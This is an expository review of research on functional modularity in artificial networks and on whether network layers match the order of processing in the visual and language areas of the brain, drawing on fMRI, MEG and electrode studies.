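Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues used. For the main comparison, they chose two tasks that have little in common. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
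| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Units were assigned to tasks by fractional task variance. A trained permutation, which searches for a better assignment, raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. A response counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be right a fifth of the time, which limits the score to about 0.8. Compared with that maximum, 0.47 is a substantial separation in a network that seemed to have none.

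In the softplus network, the linear level scored slightly below the orthogonal one, although its best possible score can't be lower, because every rotation is also an invertible linear map. The training objective rewards blocks that contain enough information for their task and doesn't maximise the index itself, so the scores are lower limits on how separable the tasks are.

A second experiment shows that a rotation is sometimes not enough. Tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, plus a signal indicating which to report. No permutation or rotation separated the two judgments, but an invertible map reached a DDI of about 0.28. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to chance, and accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. Removing the residual lowered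 both to about 72%, so both judgments also depend on something outside the two blocks.

In the same networks, regression found one direction for motion and another for colour that each accounted for about 77% of the variance in the evidence. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation appeared only with blocks of several dimensions and levelled off at around 15 to 20 dimensions.

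### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. They repainted each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, producing 640,000 pictures. One block had to place pictures of the same scene close together regardless of style, and the other had to place pictures in the same style close together regardless of scene.

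The test used 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles, so every picture had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. The researchers looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted the matches. When $Q$ could be any invertible map, the style block in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, found 16.1 times as many style matches as the content block, and the content block found 5.3 times as many scene matches as the style block. These ratios fell to 7.2 and 2.6 when $Q$ was a rotation, and to 1.1 and 1.0 when it was a permutation, so individual units did not separate style from content. The order of the three kinds of map was the same for most other designs, but the ResNets separated style from content poorly with all three.

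The language experiment compared sentences matched by grammar with sentences matched by meaning. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Artists paint through brushes in their hands when creating" but a different meaning, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the structure. With an invertible map, the meaning block in GPT-2 XL found 5% as many grammatical matches as the grammar block, and the grammar block found 21% as many paraphrases as the meaning block. With a permutation, the two blocks did equally well on both kinds of match. Saha and colleagues caution that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to find. The grammatical matches had almost no words in common at the same positions, so the grammar block must rely on something more abstract than shared words.

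In fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in higher areas that respond to objects. The meaning block predicted activity in the language network better than the grammar block did, but the model's full activations predicted it better than either block.

Saha and colleagues describe these splits in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but they ablated blocks only in the recurrent networks. Their vision and language results come from finding neighbours, which is closer to probing. These results show that content and style, or grammar and meaning, can be read separately. They don't yet show that a model would still recognise objects without its style block. Saha and colleagues name such a test as the next step.

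The failure at the unit level may also depend on where they took activations, which was just before the output. In a transformer, this is the end of the residual stream, where single units have no special role. Han and colleagues found largely distinct units for different kinds of reasoning inside the MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. That function gives the unit axes a special role, so features are more likely to align with them. The vision results support this explanation only in part. Permutations separated style slightly better in VGG networks, which use ReLU units (ratios of 1.4 to 2.1), than in Swin (1.1 to 1.2), but they worked as well in two transformers trained without labels as they did in VGG.

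### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

An invertible map is so flexible that it might create a separation instead of finding one. Suppose one weighted sum of a layer's units gives colour and a different one gives shape. A map that uses these two sums as coordinates separates the features, and researchers can always extend it to an invertible map. Almost any two features that linear probes can read accurately can therefore count as linearly modular in the sense of readable blocks. Only the limit on stretching rules anything out, and some of the maps that Saha and colleagues trained on vision models had condition numbers of around 10,000. A separation that needs only a rotation is better evidence of how the layer is organised.

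Several controls address the worry. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps had an average DDI of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, training on shuffled content and style labels also removed the separation.

These results rule out a map that creates modules where none exist, but the controls are easy to pass. A random map has little chance of finding the right directions among 256 dimensions, and shuffled answers contain no information for a block to capture. Pairs of real tasks that overlap are a harder control. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, and with another that adds irrelevant stimuli. The network performs all of these tasks, so the information is present, but the highest DDI for such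 pairs was 0.05 over every setting they tried. An attempt to separate a picture's exact content from its category also failed, as it should, because knowing which handwritten 7 a picture shows includes knowing that it shows a 7.

The method can thus fail when one function contains another. It could also make the opposite error, because two features that vary independently in the researchers' pictures might be separable in any network that keeps both, trained or not. Applying the same maps to networks with random weights would show how much of the separation comes from training.

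The level at which modules appear affects how easily one can be removed alone. A stroke damages neighbouring neurons and can't remove a direction, so it can impair one ability alone only if the neurons for that ability lie close together. In an artificial network, anyone who knows $Q$ can remove a block at any level.

### Energy and interference

Neural activity accounts for roughly 20% of the human body's energy use, and a code in which few neurons are active at a time saves much of that energy. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to achieve such a code, so specialised regions may exist partly because they save energy.

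Han and colleagues point out that the need to save energy can't explain specialised units in language models, whose training does not penalise active units. That need may still have shaped the brain, but specialisation can evidently arise without it.

Han and colleagues propose that interference between tasks causes modularity in language models. To predict the next word of a detective story, a model may have to parse a sentence, guess a motive and work out the path of a bullet. If its representations for these tasks mixed, each would corrupt the others. Mixing would also hamper learning, because a correction that improves the model's physics could damage its grammar. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained on both faces and objects separated the two tasks, which fits this explanation, but Han and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

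Avoiding interference also doesn't fully explain why codes occupy separate units. Perpendicular directions keep two codes apart just as effectively, as the opening example shows. Saving energy favours silent units, whereas avoiding interference requires only that the codes be separable. If interference is the cause, something else must determine whether the separation lines up with units. The recurrent networks suggest that the nonlinear function is one factor. Softplus and tanh networks learned the same tasks to above 95% accuracy, but only the softplus networks divided their units. A softplus unit can stay close to zero throughout a task, which may make it easier to reserve for another.

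### Penalties on connections

A cost can also fall on connections instead of activity. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained multilayer perceptrons with three hidden layers of 300 units to do five sums on the same two binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. To the error on the sums they added a penalty on the weights, which in simplified form is

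$$l \sum_j |w_j|^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ determines how the penalty affects small weights. With $\gamma = 2$, the pull towards zero weakens in proportion to the weight, so most weights become small but not zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the pull is the same at every size and drives unneeded weights to zero.

Shi and colleagues looked for the part of the network that does each sum by silencing one weight at a time and measuring how much each answer changed. For each sum, they kept the quarter of weights in each matrix with the largest effect and silenced the rest. Without a penalty, the remaining part often did its sum incompletely. With $\gamma = 1$ and a strong enough penalty, it did almost as well on that sum as the full network, with far fewer weights, and did worse on the others. With $\gamma = 2$, the parts were larger and less specialised.

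They also scored how far each weight's influence was concentrated on one sum. By the end of training, the median score in the last of the three hidden-layer matrices was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with one five times as strong. The first matrix remained much less specialised. Each sum has its own set of outputs, so some division near the outputs is expected once a penalty has removed most connections. The early layers all work on the same two numbers, so sharing connections there incurs a smaller penalty than separating them.

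The parts could also be recombined without retraining. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the part for addition into the part for multiplication, and this chain computed $a(a+b)$ about as accurately as the full network. A penalty makes the parts more compact but isn't necessary for reusing them, since recombination also worked in networks trained without one.

The experiments show that a penalty on connections is enough to sharpen a division of labour in small networks with five explicit tasks. They are less informative about large language models, which are usually trained with a penalty closer to $\gamma = 2$, the weaker of the two penalties here.

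### Competition between groups of units

Rossigneux and Haroun produced specialised groups by making units compete for inputs. They divided a layer of 512 units into four groups, and for each picture only the group with the strongest total activity stayed on. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of picture $x$ assigned to group $k$, computed by applying softmax to the groups' activity. They trained the network on

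$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(q(x))\big]}_{\text{decide clearly}} - \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]\big)}_{\text{use every group}}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is low when one group has nearly the whole share and high when the shares are equal. The first entropy term pushes the network to choose one group firmly for each picture. The other pushes it to use all groups equally often overall, since otherwise one group could win every picture, improve fastest and keep winning. Neither term depends on the class labels.

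On 100 ImageNet classes, the network with competing groups was 57.8% accurate, against 58.8% for an ordinary one. Knowing which group won gave 0.65 nats of information about the class, compared with 0.04 nats from knowing which of four arbitrary groups was most active in the ordinary network. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and knowing which of four groups won can give at most 1.39 nats.) The same group won for classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs, about three times as often as chance would predict. Training the weights to form tightly linked clusters, instead of making groups compete, raised the information only to 0.05 nats, another sign that dense links alone don't produce specialised functions.

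The ablation results are much less dramatic. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most, removed each group in turn, and compared the loss on the group's own classes with the loss on the other classes.

| Network and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing, second layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
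| Competing, third layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the difference was almost the same as in the ordinary network, even though the information about class had risen eighteenfold. Any block of units is somewhat more active for some classes than for others, and removing it tends to hurt those classes most. Competition made the groups much easier to interpret, but it made the network's reliance on them clearly more selective only in the third layer.

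Depth mattered here too. Competition in the first of these layers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in a single comparison, while competition in the third raised it by 0.3 points. Early features are probably useful for too many classes to belong to one group. Groups also had to compete during training to become self-sufficient. When all groups stayed active throughout training, they still developed preferences for certain classes but performed poorly alone.

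### Units on a sheet

In the cortex, neurons with similar responses tend to lie close together, which keeps connections short. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, imposed such a layout on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes in pictures, sound and text. After each layer they inserted a trainable linear map onto a flat sheet, and they joined the sheets for all layers into one. They trained the resulting model, Topo-Omni, on about 4,500 videos to reproduce the original model's outputs and to make the correlation between two units' activity match their closeness on the sheet. Because the maps are trainable, the units on the sheet can represent new axes instead of the original units, much as with Saha and colleagues' $Q$.

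AlKhamissi and colleagues used the stimuli from Marvi and colleagues' brain localiser and found clusters selective for faces, scenes, bodies, objects and words, and others for language, hard arithmetic and theory of mind. The face cluster's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area. Its preference for faces was modest, with a d-prime of 0.36, well below the 0.65 that Lado and Dobs required to call a unit face-selective. The language cluster's preference was much stronger, with a d-prime of 1.39.

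For faces, interventions gave clearer results than selectivity did. When the researchers suppressed the top 10% of face units in the vision part of the model, it could hardly identify faces, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely affected faces. When the researchers instead drove 15% of the face units towards the activity typical of faces, the model reported a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed. Driving body, scene or object units had a much weaker effect, so the evidence that a cluster can cause a perception by itself comes mostly from faces.

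The layout seems to determine where specialised units are, more than whether they exist. A version trained without the spatial goal matched human response profiles about as well. Both versions and the original model predicted brain activity and answered questions with nearly equal accuracy. Localisers and ablation also work without a layout, so the layout's contribution is to group the units into compact patches, which makes the experiment more like stimulating or injuring one spot in a brain. To show that short connections also make functions more separable, researchers would have to repeat the suppression in the version without the spatial goal and find more damage to other functions.

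### A shared workspace

A system made of specialised parts also needs some way to share results between them. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many otherwise separate processes, and that this selection is what people can report and reason about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar, named the J-space, in Anthropic's language model Claude. In a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

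According to Anthropic, many tasks draw on the same content in this space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns are another case of a weak signal that matters, since they are smaller than others in the same model but changing them changes its answers. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the space, it still conversed normally and grammatically, but lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions.

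This is only half of a double dissociation, and grammar may survive because it is easier or more redundant. The other half would be finding a part whose removal damages grammar but spares reasoning through the J-space.

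## Does the order of layers match the order of processing in the brain?

Visual signals reach the cortex in V1, at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs forward from there through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In many trained image networks, the order of layers matches this order of areas. Early layers best predict activity in V1, middle layers in V2 to V4, and deep layers in IT, according to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* But the match depends on how researchers pair layers with areas, and it could arise even if the brain does not process images the way the network does.

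### Matching a layer to an area or a moment

The most common tool is an *encoding model*, which uses regression to predict brain activity from a layer. A person in a scanner and a network receive the same pictures. For each voxel $v$ and layer $\ell$, the researcher finds the weighted sum of the layer's activations $\phi_\ell$ that best predicts the voxel's response $y_v$, then scores the prediction on new pictures:

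$$r_{v,\ell} = \text{corr}\big(y_v,\ w_{v,\ell}\cdot\phi_\ell\big).$$

Averaging the scores of an area's voxels gives one score for each layer, and the layer with the highest score is the area's best match. A *best-layer curve* plots this layer for each area along the stream. If the curve rises from V1 to IT, the order of the layers matches the order of the areas. RSA can be used instead of the regression. It compares the distances between pictures in a layer with those in an area, but gives more weight to features with high variance.

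fMRI is too slow to show when brain activity matches each layer, because it follows blood flow and blurs events over several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and can track them millisecond by millisecond, but it locates them poorly. Researchers score how well each layer matches the MEG signal at every moment after a picture appears, and note when each layer's score peaks.

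A best-layer curve ignores how narrowly a layer wins. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Area | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 2 |
| V4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 5 |
| IT | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 8 |

The best layer rises in step with the areas, but layer 5 predicts all three almost as well as their best layers do.

### An eight-layer network compared in space and time

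Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare one network with both fMRI and MEG recordings. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network to recognise 683 categories of everyday objects, and recorded brain activity in fifteen people as they viewed 118 new photographs.

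In the fMRI data, the low layers matched only the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and the high layers matched areas further forward. This held in both the ventral stream and the *dorsal stream*, a second visual pathway that runs up into the parietal lobe. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so Cichy and colleagues also tested what each layer matched after removing its overlap with the others, and they found the same order.

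Layer order matched timing in the brain less closely. Across all eight layers, the correlation between depth and peak time was 0.35. Deeper layers clearly peaked later only among the last four, while the relationship among the first four was weak and negative.

To find out where the order came from, Cichy and colleagues repeated the MEG comparison with networks of the same design but different training.

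| Network | Correlation between depth and peak time |
|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 0.35 |
| Trained on scenes | 0.44 |
| Trained on objects with randomly assigned labels | −0.01 |
| Trained on images of noise | −0.04 |
| Untrained | −0.60 |

All five networks resembled brain activity to some extent, and the untrained one even matched V1 better than the network trained on objects did. The architecture was therefore enough to produce some similarity. But the order of layers matched the order of processing in the brain only when the network had to learn real categories. The match was missing in the untrained network and in the two that had learned meaningless labels or noise, so neither the architecture nor training as such was enough to produce it.

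### Good predictions without the right order

Later networks recognise objects far better than this one, but their layers don't necessarily follow the brain's order more closely. Yang, Gee and Shi, in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024), compared vision transformers using fMRI from three people. Instead of picking one best layer for each voxel, they learned a set of weights $\omega_\ell$ over all $L$ layers, which sum to 1. The voxel's average depth in the network is then

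$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell-1}{L-1}\,\omega_\ell,$$

which is 0 if only the first layer counts and 1 if only the last does. They gave V1 an ideal depth of 0, V2 and V3 0.33, an area that responds to places 0.66, and an area that responds to bodies 1. The *hierarchy slope* is the slope of the line that best relates the voxels' depths to these ideal values. A slope of 1 would mean that the network spreads its layers over the areas exactly as the ideal requires.

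The next table gives this slope for a standard-sized model of each kind and for the largest one, with the share of variance in brain activity that each model explained.

| Training | Slope, standard | Slope, largest | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (pictures with captions) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet labels | 0.39 | 0.27 | 12.1% | 11.7% |
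| SAM (outlining objects) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 12.8% | 13.2% |

The largest MAE model predicted brain activity as well as the largest CLIP model, although its slope was less than half as steep. Larger SAM models predicted brain activity better, but the order of their layers matched the brain's order of processing less well. A network can therefore contain the information needed to predict brain activity without arranging it in the brain's order.

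CLIP's slope was 0.11 for a version trained on much less data, and it rose as both the model and its training set grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that captions help because they mention bodies and faces. The last layers of the ImageNet and SAM models matched areas in the middle of the visual system instead. But the top of the scale is an area that responds to bodies, so a model trained on a task that rarely requires representing people could score badly even if it processes everything else in a brain-like order.

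### Feeding brain activity into a network

Encoding models and RSA both measure how much variation a layer and a brain area share. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) argue that much of this shared variation may play no part in recognising the object. Their alternative resembles activation patching, except that the inserted activity comes from a brain. They fitted a linear map from a brain area's activity to the activations of one layer of VGG-16. For a new picture, they put the translated brain activity into that layer, ran the later layers, and checked whether the network still recognised the object.

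In two sets of human fMRI data, every area worked best when Sexton and Love fed its activity into a late layer. This included V1, which should have worked best in an early layer if the two orders matched. A third data set came from electrodes in V4 and IT of macaque monkeys. The pictures did not fit VGG-16's labels, so Sexton and Love compared the network's output for the brain activity with its output for the picture itself. Both areas again worked best in late layers. When they reanalysed the same monkey data with a conventional measure of shared variation, they found the usual pattern, in which early areas match early layers and late areas match late layers.

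They propose that IT sends information about the object's category back to earlier areas. Most activity in V4 would still reflect simple properties of the picture, but the small part useful for recognition would come largely from IT. They tested this with *Granger causality*, which measures whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. Spike counts in V4 first helped to predict those in IT, but when they looked at the information that could drive VGG-16's answer, IT first helped to predict V4. This fits the proposal, although a third area that sends signals to both could produce the same result.

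One objection is that early layers are at a disadvantage because they need much finer detail than brain recordings provide. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to support it. They also found that VGG-16 tends to remove noise added at an early layer instead of amplifying it, and that early layers worked well when the source was an image rather than brain activity. These checks show that the method can detect a match with an early layer, but they don't settle the objection, because a network that can remove random noise may still be unable to restore details that the scanner never recorded. So V1's failure in early layers is weak evidence against the usual order. Its success in late layers is more informative, because it means that V1 activity contains information related to object category, whether from feedback or from simple visual differences between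 categories.

### Predicting the brain without a hierarchy

A match between layers and areas might also result from the network's design. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "hierarchy". In a *compositional* hierarchy, later areas require more nonlinear steps than earlier ones. In an *entailment* hierarchy, later areas build on what earlier areas compute, so a good model of V4 must contain a good model of V1. In an *integration* hierarchy, later areas combine information from a larger part of the picture.

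St-Yves and colleagues trained networks directly on fMRI data from eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One network had a single chain of layers that predicted activity in all the areas from V1 to V4. Another had a branch for each area, and each branch was trained separately. In both networks, the prediction for a voxel could use any layer of its chain or branch.

The two networks predicted brain activity about equally well from V1 to V3, but the branched network did better for 68% of voxels in V4. The branched network had more parameters, and neither design had a clear advantage when the researchers matched the networks' capacity.

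In the single chain, the share of the prediction that depended on the lower half of the layers fell from about 60% in V1 to about 30% in V4, as a compositional hierarchy requires. In the branched network, that share was about 75% from V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4, so deep layers were not necessary to predict V4.

To test for entailment, St-Yves and colleagues froze the layers trained for one area and fitted a new readout for another. If later areas build on earlier ones, layers trained for V4 should also predict V1, but layers trained for V1 should predict V4 less well. An index of this pattern, where 1 means strict entailment and 0 means none, was 0.9 for the single-chain network and 0.3 for the branched network. Only the integration hierarchy appeared in both networks.

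This may explain why best-layer curves rise so often. Voxels in V4 respond to larger parts of a picture than voxels in V1 do. In a network whose layers form a single chain, only the deeper layers combine information over large parts of a picture, so V4 matches deeper layers even if its activity doesn't require more steps of processing.

The branched network is not a realistic model of the brain's wiring, because removing its V1 branch would leave the other three unaffected, whereas inactivating V1 in a brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. But the experiment does undermine the argument that the brain processes information in a hierarchy because a hierarchical network predicts its activity accurately. The experiment did not test areas beyond V4, and activity in IT might be harder to predict without many processing steps. Even for these early areas, the models explained between 37%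 and 78% of the variance that a perfect model could have explained, so a hierarchy might still help explain the rest.

### Features shared at every depth

Most of these comparisons treat each layer as a whole. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, broke layers into their principal components and examined over 200,000 of them. The networks differed in their random starting weights, their design or their training task. A component's *universality* is how accurately a typical other network's activations predict it, and its brain similarity is how accurately fMRI activity from the visual cortex predicts it.

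Chen and Bonner found that most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. The few that nearly all networks shared were the most brain-like, and they occurred in every sampled layer. In trained networks, more widely shared components resembled brain activity more closely, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.68. Widely shared components tend to have high variance, but the correlation was still 0.29 to 0.40 after controlling for each component's rank by variance. Untrained networks shared components too, but these resembled brain activity much less.

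Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal components with little effect on its similarity to the brain under RSA. A high RSA score may therefore depend on a very small part of a network.

This doesn't directly contradict the usual order. Chen and Bonner predicted each component from all the layers of another network together, so a component from a late layer in one network could match an early layer in another. They also kept only the highest value in each kernel's map, which discards information about position. But if the most brain-like features recur throughout a network, that would help explain why layers at very different depths can predict the same area almost equally well.

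### What happens to uninformative features

A more specific comparison tracks features that matter little for recognising an object, such as the brightness of a patch, through both the network and the brain. If both discard these features in a similar order, that would be better evidence of similar processing than a general match between layers and brain areas.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a layer is the number of coordinates needed to specify where its activations lie for a given set of pictures. A curved sheet in a space of 1,000 units has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although PCA may need many components to describe it. One estimator, Two-NN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. For $n$ points, the estimate is approximately

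$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension but only about 7% further in ten, because the volume around a point grows much faster with distance in higher dimensions.

In convolutional networks, the intrinsic dimension first rises through the layers and then falls sharply. One proposal is that it rises because the early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation, such as differences in luminance and contrast. If brightness dominates, pictures vary mainly along one line and the dimension is low. Removing that variation leaves many weaker differences, which spread the pictures along more dimensions. The dimension would later fall because the network groups pictures in a way that suits classification.

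In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in rats. They analysed recordings from 771 neurons in four successive visual areas of anaesthetised rats that were shown ten objects in 38 views each. Intrinsic dimension was lowest in V1, rose to a peak in the third area and fell in the fourth. In earlier analyses of the same recordings, single neurons had carried less and less information about luminance and contrast from V1 to the fourth area. The evidence for the fall in dimension is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because the fall depends on a single area.

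Muratore and colleagues then measured how much information single units in VGG-16 carry about four properties of the image patch they respond to. For each unit and property, they divided the mutual information between the unit's activation and the property by the property's entropy, so a value of 1 would mean the activation determines the property completely.

Information about luminance fell with depth, and training caused a large loss in the first layer. The positive and negative weights in a trained kernel nearly cancel, so an evenly lit patch produces almost no output however bright it is. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer, then fell below its level in an untrained network. Information about edge orientation followed the same pattern but peaked in the fifth layer. The network thus seems to extract simple features and then discard them. In rats and monkeys,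 the share of neurons tuned to a single orientation also falls along the ventral stream, while the share tuned to combinations that form corners rises.

These measurements concern single units and neurons, but many of them together may still carry the feature. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that patterns of activity across voxels reveal orientation in macaques from V1 through IT. The IT voxels that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and neither were the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of networks.

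Hong and colleagues also found in 2016 that information about an object's position and size grows along the monkey ventral stream. Neither property helps to name the object, so the stream can't be discarding everything irrelevant to the object's category. The results are compatible if the brightness of a patch and the position of an object are different kinds of information. Brightness is present in the light that reaches the eye and changes with the weather. To find an object's position, the visual system has to work out which edges belong together, much as it does to find the category, and an animal needs to know the position to reach for the object.

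### Layers as the steps of a parser

Researchers have compared the layers of language models with the steps that older software used to analyse a sentence. That software followed a fixed sequence, called a pipeline. It labelled each word's part of speech, worked out the grammatical structure, found the names, identified who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to what they referred to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed the layers of BERT for these kinds of information and found that they appeared in the same order.

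The order is an average over many sentences. Tenney and colleagues traced individual sentences through the layers and found that BERT could resolve an ambiguity late, or correct an earlier interpretation, using information from a step that usually comes later. For example, a model might classify "duck" as a noun or a verb only after identifying who is doing what. A strict pipeline could not do this, because it would finish each step before starting the next.

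*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT and in a multilingual one, but the information for each task was spread over many layers. Even for parts of speech, different distinctions were readable in different layers. The most useful layers for most tasks were early in the second half of the network, so the order was only a loose one.

Goldstein and colleagues, whose study of timing appears below, cite more recent work that raises further doubts. In some of it, the length of the context changed which linguistic features different layers handled, and in other studies a layer's function varied with the input. Length could account for part of the original order. A pronoun is often many words away from the person it refers to, whereas the neighbouring words are usually enough to identify a word's part of speech. If combining distant words takes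 more layers, pronouns would come last even without a separate stage for them.

### The timing of responses to words

Brain recordings can test whether the order of layers matches the order of processing without requiring researchers to choose the right linguistic steps. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of GPT-2 XL with recordings from nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The researchers used each of the model's 48 layers to predict the activity at each electrode, in steps of 25 milliseconds from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and recorded when the prediction was most accurate.

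| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and peak time |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

These figures are for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. The early peak might reflect a prediction of the word or a trace of the words before it. The researchers found a similar order with the newer model Llama 2. An *Author Correction* (2026) replaced incorrectly drawn plots of the regional results, but the errors did not affect the conclusions.

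Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the order had a trivial cause. If early layers mainly represented the previous word and late layers the current one, later layers would best predict brain activity at later times without any further similarity to the brain. The researchers compared the real layers with artificial ones that gradually blended the first layer into the last, and the real layers showed a significantly stronger order. Features based on the traditional steps (sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning) also predicted brain activity, but less well and without a matching order in time.

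The high correlations make the result look more precise than it is. Neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so 48 layers do not provide 48 independent observations. The researchers shuffled the layers in one significance test, which doesn't account for this similarity. The result has stronger support from a separate analysis, which accounted for differences between electrodes and between patients and also found a significant effect of layer.

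Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested whether the order holds for language models in general. They used MEG from only three people, but each had listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They predicted the models' activations from the brain instead of the reverse, using nine layers per model. When they averaged the results over nine models, the correlation between layer depth and peak time was 0.99. The lowest correlation for a single model was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL.

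The match between the order of layers and the order of processing in the brain depended on model size and the amount of context. In the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 (not significant) in the smallest model to 0.96 in the largest. In Llama-3.2 3B, it was 0.19 when the model received one word at a time and 0.93 when it received 1,000 words of context. Untrained models did not show this match. Models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, matched brain activity about as well as the others but followed its timing much less closely.

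Two of the nine models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not ordinary transformers, so the match doesn't depend on that design. It also held for both the most and the least predictable words, so it doesn't depend only on the ability to guess the next word. The data support the claim that information readable from deeper layers tends to become readable later in the brain. Raugel and colleagues go further and conclude that models and brains share a "computational path", but two systems could make information readable in the same order while computing it in different ways.

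The evidence on which layers best match language regions is less consistent. In *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026), people watched films with a story. The lower layers of Qwen-2.5-Omni best matched early visual and auditory cortex, and its deepest layers best matched language regions such as the inferior frontal gyrus. This is roughly the expected order, although the input included pictures and sound as well as words.

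*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compared brain regions by how sensitive their best-matching layers are to individual words, using only the first third of each model's layers. In GPT-2, this sensitivity fell steadily from auditory areas to higher ones. In Llama-2 it showed no consistent direction, and in Phi-2 it rose. One likely reason is that sensitivity doesn't decline steadily with depth in Llama-2 and Phi-2, so "early" and "late" layers don't have the same meaning in all three models.

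### Feedback, parallel pathways and shortcuts

In an ordinary image network, information passes through each layer once, in one direction. In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence one another repeatedly. The results on word timing fit this design better than a one-to-one match between layers and areas. Goldstein and colleagues found that activity within a single region matched the whole sequence of layers, in order, over time. They suggest this is closer to a recurrent network, which reuses the same units at every step. However, predictive accuracy can't distinguish the two designs. St-Yves and colleagues cite work in which very deep networks without feedback predicted neural signals as well as recurrent networks did, even signals that probably came from feedback.

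The order of brain areas also depends on which property one uses to rank them. V3 responds sooner than V2, for instance, which suggests it comes earlier, but its neurons respond to larger parts of the picture, as a later area's would.

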